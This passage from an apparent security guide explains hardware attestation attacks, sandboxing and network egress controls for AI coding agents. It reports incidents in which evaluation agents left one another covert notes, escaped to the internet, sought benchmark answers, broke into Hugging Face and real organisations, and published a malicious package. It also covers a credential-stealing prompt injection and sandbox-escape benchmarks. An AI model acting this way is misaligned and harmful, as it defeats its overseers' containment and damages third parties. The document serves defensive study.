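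The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is *deterministic*: the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can use this to build a dictionary. When the processor signs something, it uses a secret one-time number, which it handles a few bits at a time by looking up entries in a table. In a toy version with two bits at a time, the attacker first learns what each of the four entries looks like when encrypted:

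| Secret bits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted entry | K7 | P2 | D9 | M4 |

If D9, K7 and M4 then cross the wire, the secret number is 10 00 11. Once the attacker knows the full secret number, they can calculate the signing key from the finished signature with simple arithmetic, and the attack required watching only one signature.

Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the server's operating system to place the right data in the right memory module and pause the processor at the right moments. Once the attacker has stolen the key, they no longer need the server. The key can certify new signing keys, which can sign a report with any contents on any computer. A report with the approved hashes, the customer's nonce and the attacker's own public key passes all the gateway's checks. Chuang and colleagues also presented a GPU report from someone else's computer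 as their own, and ran AI workloads without a TEE while passing the checks for Nvidia's confidential mode.

Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) replied that physical attacks are out of scope for these products, and AMD said it planned no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update can't change how its existing processors encrypt memory. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" this technology is supposed to address.

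The chipmakers' reply is reasonable for a customer who worries about remote intruders or other tenants and trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings. If Alice's employer uses a model on a large cloud, it is probably in this position. A remote intruder can't solder anything, and a dishonest employee would need both physical access and control of the operating system.

The reply doesn't help when the operator may be the attacker. Some of the cheap marketplace sellers that Dragos investigated were logging their customers' prompts. Such a seller owns the server, controls its software and can open its case at any time. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks that let anyone join with a valid attestation report.

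Some of these networks now also check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from a list of individual processors in known locations. This makes a stolen key much less useful, but it means trusting the data centre's owner again, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a newer interposer attack that doesn't require extracting a key. They built a small board that drops chosen writes to memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts normally, and can't detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, they used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The board takes minutes to install and runs at full memory speed, so it is harder to notice than TEE.fail's equipment. The attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker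 News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks from 2026 need no physical access, so the chipmakers' reply doesn't cover them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up a table of who may access each page of memory. The cloud operator controls the firmware that configures the connections inside the chip. Malicious firmware can leave those connections unlocked and redirect the security processor's writes so that they are lost and the table is never set up, yet the chip reports no problem. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time.

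AMD has released firmware updates for three generations of processors. Its attestation reports include the firmware version, so the gateway in Alice's example can refuse any server that doesn't have the update.

In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same internal connections. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, which returns the responses the start-up checks expect. It also lets the host change protected memory and forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both this attack and *SKYFALL*, which lets a malicious host recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

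Prompts can leak even when the attestation report is accurate. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a tool that recovers users' prompts from Intel TDX. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The host can't read the table's encrypted memory, but it can detect which parts the tokenizer accesses and work out the words one by one. The lookup happens on the processor before the prompt reaches the GPU, so the GPU's protections don't prevent the leak.

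Intel excludes this kind of leak from what TDX promises to prevent. In November 2025 Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and companies that use confidential computing for private AI services, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt contains. It is slower, but most of the processing time is still spent running the model. Because the tokenizer is part of the serving software, the attested evidence can include its hash, which a customer could check to confirm that a provider has installed the safer version.

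## Isolating the code a model runs

A TEE protects a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. In step 2 of Alice's task, her computer instead needs protection from the code it runs, because the agent is about to run a test suite that it has just edited.

When the agent starts the tests, the operating system creates a *process* (a running program) under Alice's user account. The process makes *system calls* to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to do things such as open a file or connect to a network address. The kernel checks whether Alice's account has permission to open a file, but not whether a test suite has any reason to open it. An ordinary process can therefore read her saved cloud credentials, the keys she uses to log in to other machines, and all her other projects. It can also delete files, contact any address on the internet, and start more programs with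 the same access.

Checking tool calls doesn't help much to control the code a model runs. For example, the harness receives one tool call to run a test suite, and the tests may then open thousands of files without another call.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but also told the agent to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and gave a classifier nothing unusual to detect.

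### Rules in the operating system

Linux and macOS can restrict a process more tightly than the user's account does. Coding agents mostly rely on four mechanisms:

- **seccomp** (Linux) limits which system calls a process can make. Its filter can read the type of call, but not the file name, which sits elsewhere in the process's memory. It can block a whole kind of operation, but it can't distinguish a project file from a login key.
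- **Landlock** (Linux) fills that gap with a list of folders the process may read or write. It can also restrict network ports.
- **bubblewrap** (Linux) uses *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the system. If a folder is not in that view, the process can't find it at all.
- **Seatbelt** (macOS) applies a written profile of allowed and forbidden operations. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but major applications such as Chrome still use it.

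The restrictions also apply to every program the process starts, so a test can't avoid them by launching a helper.

These mechanisms can be very fast. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp and added about 5 milliseconds to each command. The Redis database ran as fast inside the tool as outside it, within the normal variation between runs. Python, Node and the test program pytest worked unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

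Fixed rules are often too loose because a task needs different permissions at different stages. Installing a library requires network access and permission to write to the library folder, while running the tests may require neither. Sandlock lets the harness tighten the rules when the test program starts, without restarting anything.

Some tools don't work under such rules. Anthropic lists Docker and Watchman, which monitors files for changes, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. The agent also needs to know why a command failed. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor, kept repeating blocked commands until its developers named the restriction in the error messages.

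The main weakness is that the confined process still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the whole machine, however strict the rules are. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses and recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on a machine that several customers share.

### Containers

A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in its own namespaces, usually with limits on memory and processor time. The container starts with only the files in its *image*, the template its developer built, plus any shared folders. The whole agent can run inside the container, so the restrictions also cover the parts of the harness that read and edit files.

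*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers also share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. They can be weaker than operating-system rules, since a container with too many privileges gives less protection than a strict Landlock policy.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Redis handled about 76% as many requests in a Docker container as it did without one, and its slowest requests took roughly three times as long. Redis handles many small requests, so a test suite that mostly computes would probably slow down less. On a Mac, containers run inside a Linux virtual machine and support only Linux programs, so they can't be used to test a Mac application.

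### A substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google develops, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the code inside can reach much less of the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to break out of that program to control the machine. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

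Intercepting every call takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. The slower reads hardly mattered there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model. Alice's test suite may read thousands of files, so she could notice the difference. Wang and Zheng also warn that build tools can fail if they depend on subtle details of how system calls behave.

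### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware separates the virtual machine from the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hardware or in the *virtual machine monitor*, the program that runs the virtual machine.

Firecracker, an open-source virtual machine monitor from AWS, leaves out almost every device so that there is less code to attack. According to AWS, a Firecracker *microVM* has a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting it. It starts in under 125 milliseconds with the default settings on a large AWS server. For a small machine, the monitor adds at most 5 MiB to the memory that the guest's kernel and programs need. Firecracker doesn't support GPUs or other accelerators, so it can't run tests that need them.

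Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines for Cursor on the Mac because the machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, built one for the Mac using Apple's virtualization software. Prasakis compared it with four similar products on 23 features, such as sharing files and opening network ports. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of them, and the other three had 12. The comparison didn't measure speed or memory use, so it doesn't show whether SideKernel avoids the problems Cursor found. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests.

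Virtual machines can cause other practical problems. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, originally ran entirely inside one, so the product didn't work if it failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. Corporate security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't see into the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but these arrive after the fact.

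The table compares the four approaches. The startup times come from Wang and Zheng, who describe measurements only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are rough.

| Approach | Shared with the host | What one flaw could expose | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and often most files for reading | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap |
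| Container | The kernel | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel | The Sentry program and whatever it can reach | About 200 ms |
| Firecracker | The hardware and the monitor | One virtual machine, or the host if the flaw is in the monitor | About 100 ms |

Startup time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. If Alice's agent runs 200 commands, starting the sandboxes takes 60 seconds with containers (200 × 0.3 seconds), 20 seconds with microVMs, or just over one second with Sandlock. Using one container for the whole task reduces the wait to 0.3 seconds, but files left by one command can then affect the next.

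### WebAssembly

WebAssembly doesn't fit neatly into this ranking, because its boundary is inside a program rather than in the kernel or the hardware. Developers compile code into a compact set of instructions, and a *runtime* executes them. The code can use only the functions that the runtime offers, so it can't open files if the runtime offers no way to do so.

The runtime is an ordinary process on the host, so a flaw in it could expose everything that process can access. A company can reduce this risk by putting the runtime inside a container or a virtual machine.

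WebAssembly is a poor match for step 2, because Alice's tests may start other programs or load libraries that nobody has compiled for it. Capsule, the only WebAssembly product among the 22 sandboxes Prasakis lists, doesn't offer the interactive command line that coding agents use. WebAssembly is more practical for small tools with a fixed purpose, such as a file format converter.

### What coding agents ship in 2026

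The leading coding agents all include a sandbox based on operating-system rules, but their defaults differ. The table summarises documentation from May to November 2026: Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Where sandboxed commands can write | How users can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | The working folder and a temporary folder | Leave it off, exclude certain commands, or approve a retry outside it |
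| Codex | On | The working folder and temporary folders | Choose full access, also available as `--yolo` |
| Cursor | On in the recommended mode, for commands that can work within its limits | The working folder and temporary folders | Choose "Run Everything" |

Claude Code's sandbox, which users must turn on, covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and accessing the web follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. A second guide from Anthropic therefore says that this sandbox is not enough for unattended work, and recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that wraps the entire program.

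Claude Code also fails open by default, running commands without a sandbox if a required package such as bubblewrap is missing. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead, and can block it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff similarly limits Codex to its two sandboxed modes.

Limits on reading are weaker than limits on writing. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. Cursor's default also allows reading outside the project, though users have been able to restrict this since 1 October 2026. Zed, another code editor with an agent, also lets sandboxed commands read most files. With these defaults, Alice's tests couldn't change her login keys but might be able to read them, so keeping the keys on her computer would depend on the network rules.

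Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents, and only 26 (38%) were running an agent in a sandbox. Another 35 had never used a sandbox, and most of those had never considered it. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts and university forums. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers could be lower. Among the 33 people who had experience with sandboxes, the most common complaints were difficulty with networking and having to set up their tools again.

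A sandbox makes an agent less annoying to use. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Betts and colleagues report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

These figures measure how often users are interrupted, not how many attacks are prevented. Part of the reduction is automatic because Claude Code can approve most sandboxed commands without asking. Alice has to trust the sandbox's limits for the commands she no longer reviews, and she is safer only if those limits would stop what she would have refused.

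### A fresh environment for each task

A sandbox that lasts for weeks collects downloaded packages, changed settings and forgotten passwords. Creating a new one for each task and deleting it afterwards prevents one task from affecting the next. For Alice's failing test, this could work as follows:

1. The harness starts a microVM from an image that contains the programming tools but no credentials.
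2. It copies in the repository and makes the agent's settings read-only.
3. It installs the packages the test needs, then closes the connection to the package registry.
4. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, while the harness outside handles the model calls.
5. The harness exports the code changes and the test results, and then deletes the microVM.

The cloud version of Codex has network access during setup, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows a connection. Secrets that the user configures are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This protects them from the agent, but a malicious package could still read them during installation. The Shai-Hulud 2 packages searched for secrets at that point, so even setup should have only the secrets it needs.

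A new process normally inherits all the environment variables of the program that started it, including any secrets they contain. Claude Code can remove chosen variables before running a command and block access to chosen files, but it has no built-in list of credentials to protect. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example that blocks files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Both rely on a list of what to block, so it is safer to deny by default, with the harness starting from an empty environment and adding only what the task needs. Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel and Tracekit Box all keep real credentials outside the virtual machine and add them to approved requests.

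A fresh sandbox can be slow to start if the agent has to download all its packages again. SideKernel lets users save an environment and reuse it for later sandboxes, but the saved environment could include a malicious package. An organisation can avoid this by building its image in a separate step from an approved list of packages, and never from a sandbox that an agent has used.

A new sandbox doesn't remove planted instructions from the files Alice shares with it, either. If one ends up in the project's notes, the agent will read it again at the start of the next task. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions.

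### Files that leave the sandbox

A file from a sandbox becomes dangerous when a trusted program outside the sandbox runs it or acts on its contents. Programs outside should therefore treat all output from a sandbox as untrusted input and never automatically run it or load settings from it.

Coding agents apply this rule by making certain files read-only even in folders where the agent can write. Claude Code protects its own settings, shell startup files and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Users can't exempt individual files. They can remove the protection only by turning off all the sandbox's file limits, which a project's own settings can't do. Codex makes its own configuration folders and the whole `.git` folder read-only. Cursor protects a similar set of files.

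Such lists can never be complete because every developer uses different tools. Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review everything the agent could have changed and, on Linux, also anything the session created.

Sandlock offers a more general solution called *copy-on-write*. When a command changes a file, Sandlock stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. Alice can then preview all the changes and accept or discard them. This works only for files, since Sandlock can't undo a network message that a command has already sent.

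The same rule applies to Alice's pull request. Until someone has reviewed it, her employer's build system should run the edited tests in another sandbox without credentials.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that allowed code to run before the user had agreed to anything. In at least one case, Claude Code acted on a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

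### How well isolation holds

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested whether AI models could break out of containers. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), created 18 tasks, each with a container that had a known weakness, and asked models to read a file outside it. Every container ran inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm.

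In the first round, the largest models usually succeeded on the easier tasks, which mostly involved common configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty, and no model solved the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Within two months of the first publication, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers found that it saturated the public tasks with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the budget of the earlier models.

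A container with a known weakness therefore gives little protection against a strong model. The tests are weaker evidence about containers that are up to date and correctly configured, because the researchers added every weakness on purpose. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in the first round used a publicly known vulnerability. The study did not cover escapes from virtual machines.

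Unknown flaws may also be a danger. Marchand and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which AI agents found 34 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Keeping a shared kernel up to date doesn't protect against unreported flaws, which is a good reason to choose gVisor or a microVM for higher-risk work.

Sandboxes are difficult to configure, even for specialists. While building their tests, Marchand and colleagues found and had to close four unintended ways out of their own setup. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software in its products have been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed. The company has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, but doesn't say what kind of sandbox. Prasakis attributes the escape of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach to a chain of vulnerabilities in the controls around them.

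For Alice, operating-system rules are a reasonable choice while she watches the agent work on her own code, if she also blocks access to her credentials. If the agent works overnight or runs packages from strangers, a disposable microVM is worth the extra setup. The employer should build it from widely used software such as gVisor or Firecracker, in which outsiders have had years to find mistakes, rather than write its own sandbox.

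## Restricting network access and shared services

Alice's test needs a library that the sandbox doesn't contain, so her agent has to fetch it from outside in step 3. The same connection could also carry her source code out. *Egress* is network traffic that leaves a sandbox or an organisation. Controlling it limits the damage from both planted instructions and malicious packages, because attackers can't use stolen data that never reaches them.

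### Default-deny egress

Under *default-deny egress*, a sandbox can connect only to outside destinations on an approved list, called an *allowlist*. For Alice's agent, the list might contain only a package registry and the code host. The model provider doesn't have to be on the list if the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox.

A basic firewall filters by numeric IP address. This works badly for large websites, which change their addresses often and may share them with thousands of unrelated sites. Organisations therefore often filter by name, using a *filtering proxy* that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf:

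1. The package installer asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses and records the attempt.
3. If the name is there, the proxy looks up its IP address and checks that the address doesn't belong to an internal machine.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions.

Installers usually read the proxy's address from a setting, which a malicious program can ignore. A firewall therefore has to block every route except the one to the proxy. The firewall should run outside the sandbox so that code that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox can't turn it off.

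### What the proxy can see

Most connections use TLS encryption, so in step 4 the proxy usually passes along data it can't read. An organisation can instead set up the proxy to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again.

| Information | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the site | As the program states it | Yes |
| Amount and timing of data | Yes | Yes |
| Which package or page | No | Yes |
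| Download or upload | Only a guess from the amounts | Yes |
| Passwords and file contents | No | Yes |

The name in the first row is not fully reliable without decryption, because on some shared hosting networks a program can ask for an approved site and then name a different one inside the encrypted connection.

The organisation can decrypt traffic by creating its own certificate authority and configuring the sandbox to trust it. The proxy can then enforce a rule such as "downloads only". But some programs accept only the real site's certificate and stop working. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, and it needs more code to handle hostile input. Anthropic's own network proxy was the one part of its containment that failed, which suggests keeping such code simple.

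### Name lookups and metadata addresses

Before a program connects to a site, it normally looks up the site's IP address through a DNS server. If the server doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The name in the query can therefore carry data to the owner, and the response can carry data back. The `ping` attack on Claude Code sent out secret keys by putting them in the names it looked up.

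Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September 2026 after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot. The proxy above avoids this problem by checking the domain name before looking it up, as long as the sandbox can't send DNS queries by any other route.

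On cloud machines, the sandbox must also block requests to the address 169.254.169.254. Programs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use this address to get information about their own machine, which can include temporary credentials, without a password. SPIRE relies on this kind of service to identify machines on AWS, but Alice's tests have no reason to use it. The organisation's outer firewall can't block these requests because they never cross it. The proxy must refuse the address too, or code in the sandbox could fetch the credentials through the proxy.

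OpenAI's technical report on the 2026 Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow permissions can limit access when such a block is missing. An agent obtained temporary credentials that let it read details of one of Hugging Face's production machines, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Sandboxes can also reveal more about their surroundings than their builders expect. AISI (2026) described an open-source agent that it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

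### What an allowed destination can do

When an allowlist approves a destination, the possible harm depends on everything that destination can do. The npm registry, for example, accepts uploads and downloads at the same address. Uploading requires an account, but a planted instruction can supply the attacker's own login token. The AI system could then upload Alice's source code as a new public package, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic would record only a connection to an approved registry.

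Other destinations have the same problem. A code host that lets the agent download a repository also lets it create one. If the sandbox can reach the model provider, the agent could use an attacker's API key to send Alice's files to the attacker's account there.

A network rule can limit which resources an agent reaches but not what it does with them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) treats these as separate questions and gives the example of a gym's booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. A decrypting proxy can limit some of the agent's actions by blocking uploads. A simpler solution is to replace the public package registry with a service that can only deliver packages.

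### Package proxies and mirrors

An *open package proxy* is an internal service that downloads any package from a public registry on request and keeps a copy. It is convenient because the sandbox needs only one allowed destination and nobody has to predict which packages a task will use. But the service has internet access and processes whatever the sandbox sends it. OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, points out in *Agent Sandboxing* that such a proxy can have flaws of its own, and recommends giving the sandbox no outbound path, even through a proxy.

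A *pre-approved mirror* holds only packages that the organisation has chosen, and it can't fetch others. For Alice's project, it could work like this:

1. The project keeps a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package it needs, including packages that other packages depend on.
2. An import job outside the agent's control downloads those versions from the public registry.
3. The job checks the hashes and scans the packages. It may also hold new versions for a few days, in case someone discovers that one is malicious.
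4. The job copies the approved packages to the mirror. Nothing else has permission to write there.
5. The sandbox downloads from the mirror, which has no connection to the internet.

| | Open package proxy | Pre-approved mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Packages available | Almost anything in the public registry | Only approved versions |
| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Wait for a new package | Seconds | Until someone or something approves it |
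| What an attacker gains by taking it over | A route to the internet and to other sandboxes | A route to other sandboxes |

The mirror's main drawback is delay. If the model's fix for Alice's test needs a library the mirror doesn't have yet, the installation fails and the agent has to stop or find another solution. A holding period also delays security fixes, so the organisation needs a way to approve those quickly.

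The last row of the table applies to every service that several sandboxes share. If 100 sandboxes can write to one package cache, a hijacked agent in one of them can leave altered files or planted instructions for the other 99, even if each sandbox is perfectly isolated from its host. Build caches, shared folders and issue trackers can spread instructions in the same way.

Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends separating read and write permissions and linking activity records across runs. When agents need to save files, the harness can give each run its own storage area that other runs can't read.

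### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI's research sandboxes used an internal package service with internet access, although many of the agents in them were supposed to have none. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe how this service became the weak point.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on the package service |
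| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team sees signs of both activities |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity makes the service fail |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
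| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. The agents were looking for the answers, and their written reasoning suggested that Hugging Face might have them.

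They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for the package service, and that credential allowed writing as well as reading. Agents could therefore leave the first notes without exploiting a software flaw. A read-only credential would have prevented those notes.

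Agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, but the agent then got out through the package service, which the controls allowed. GitLab (2026), which sells software-development tools, warns that companies can have the same problem without running evaluations of this kind.

The repairs in early July removed the shared credential from new workloads and closed the routes responders knew about. But the rebuilt service still had internet access, and agents found another flaw within days. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident didn't know the agents had built a message board or understand how significant it was.

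The decisive alert came about 54 days after the first successful internet access on 26 May. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert, but did not yet know who was responsible.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set for the whole cluster. Additional controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached internet service that some tasks need. This exception deserves close attention because the cached service, like the package service, is shared between the sandbox and the outside world.

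The company also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It now requires this monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In retrospective tests, the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI now applies denial by default to incident response for the most severe alerts. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The opposite default failed on 27 June, when responders found the suspicious activity and let the evaluation continue.

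Thirty minutes is still a long time for software, given that the flood of model requests in CrowdStrike's May case lasted only two minutes. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem, so the two periods could add up to an hour. It is working on systems that stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds and, eventually, fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

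### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but evaluators may run the same test thousands of times.

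The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Claude didn't have to escape any containment, and it got into the real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. The registry was a legitimate destination, and the harm came from permission to upload to it.

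Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. In its later alignment assessment, it judged the models more harshly, finding that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

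The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. A network block doesn't depend on how the model interprets its situation, while monitoring can. In a test, one of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the PyPI case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

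Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to work offline by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator verifies this setup before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants prompts to include the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than a statement that there is no connection, which may be wrong.

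Blocking network access isn't an option for tests that need the internet. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which researchers had deliberately given it internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model did not escape its sandbox, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

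### Can containment hold?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome of such incidents. Anthropic's four cases support this, since each began with a connection that should have been closed. Much of the OpenAI case does too, since the agents had a shared credential with write access and staff twice saw warning signs without stopping the activity. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's report confirms that agents used a recently published Linux flaw on 19 July to take over the machine running the service.

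But better maintenance would not have removed the unknown flaws that let agents reach the internet. Green also describes a problem that remains even if no agent escapes its sandbox. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he notes that agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour through a shared package cache. Ordinary agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. Combined with instructions that make an agent pass them on, this influence provides "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is an attack that spreads by copying itself, and this one would spread through channels the agents have permission to use. Green says nobody has yet seen such a self-copying instruction in the wild.

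AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that models can find unexpected routes. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

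The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A defender who noticed the attack would have had some time to respond, enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule if the alert came early. Zero Energy also tests attacks on a company network, not escapes from a sandbox. Still, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

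*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The researcher blamed the many features an attacker can reach, including the display. This is a reason to prefer stripped-down virtual machines such as Firecracker, though the finding doesn't show how well they would contain a model.

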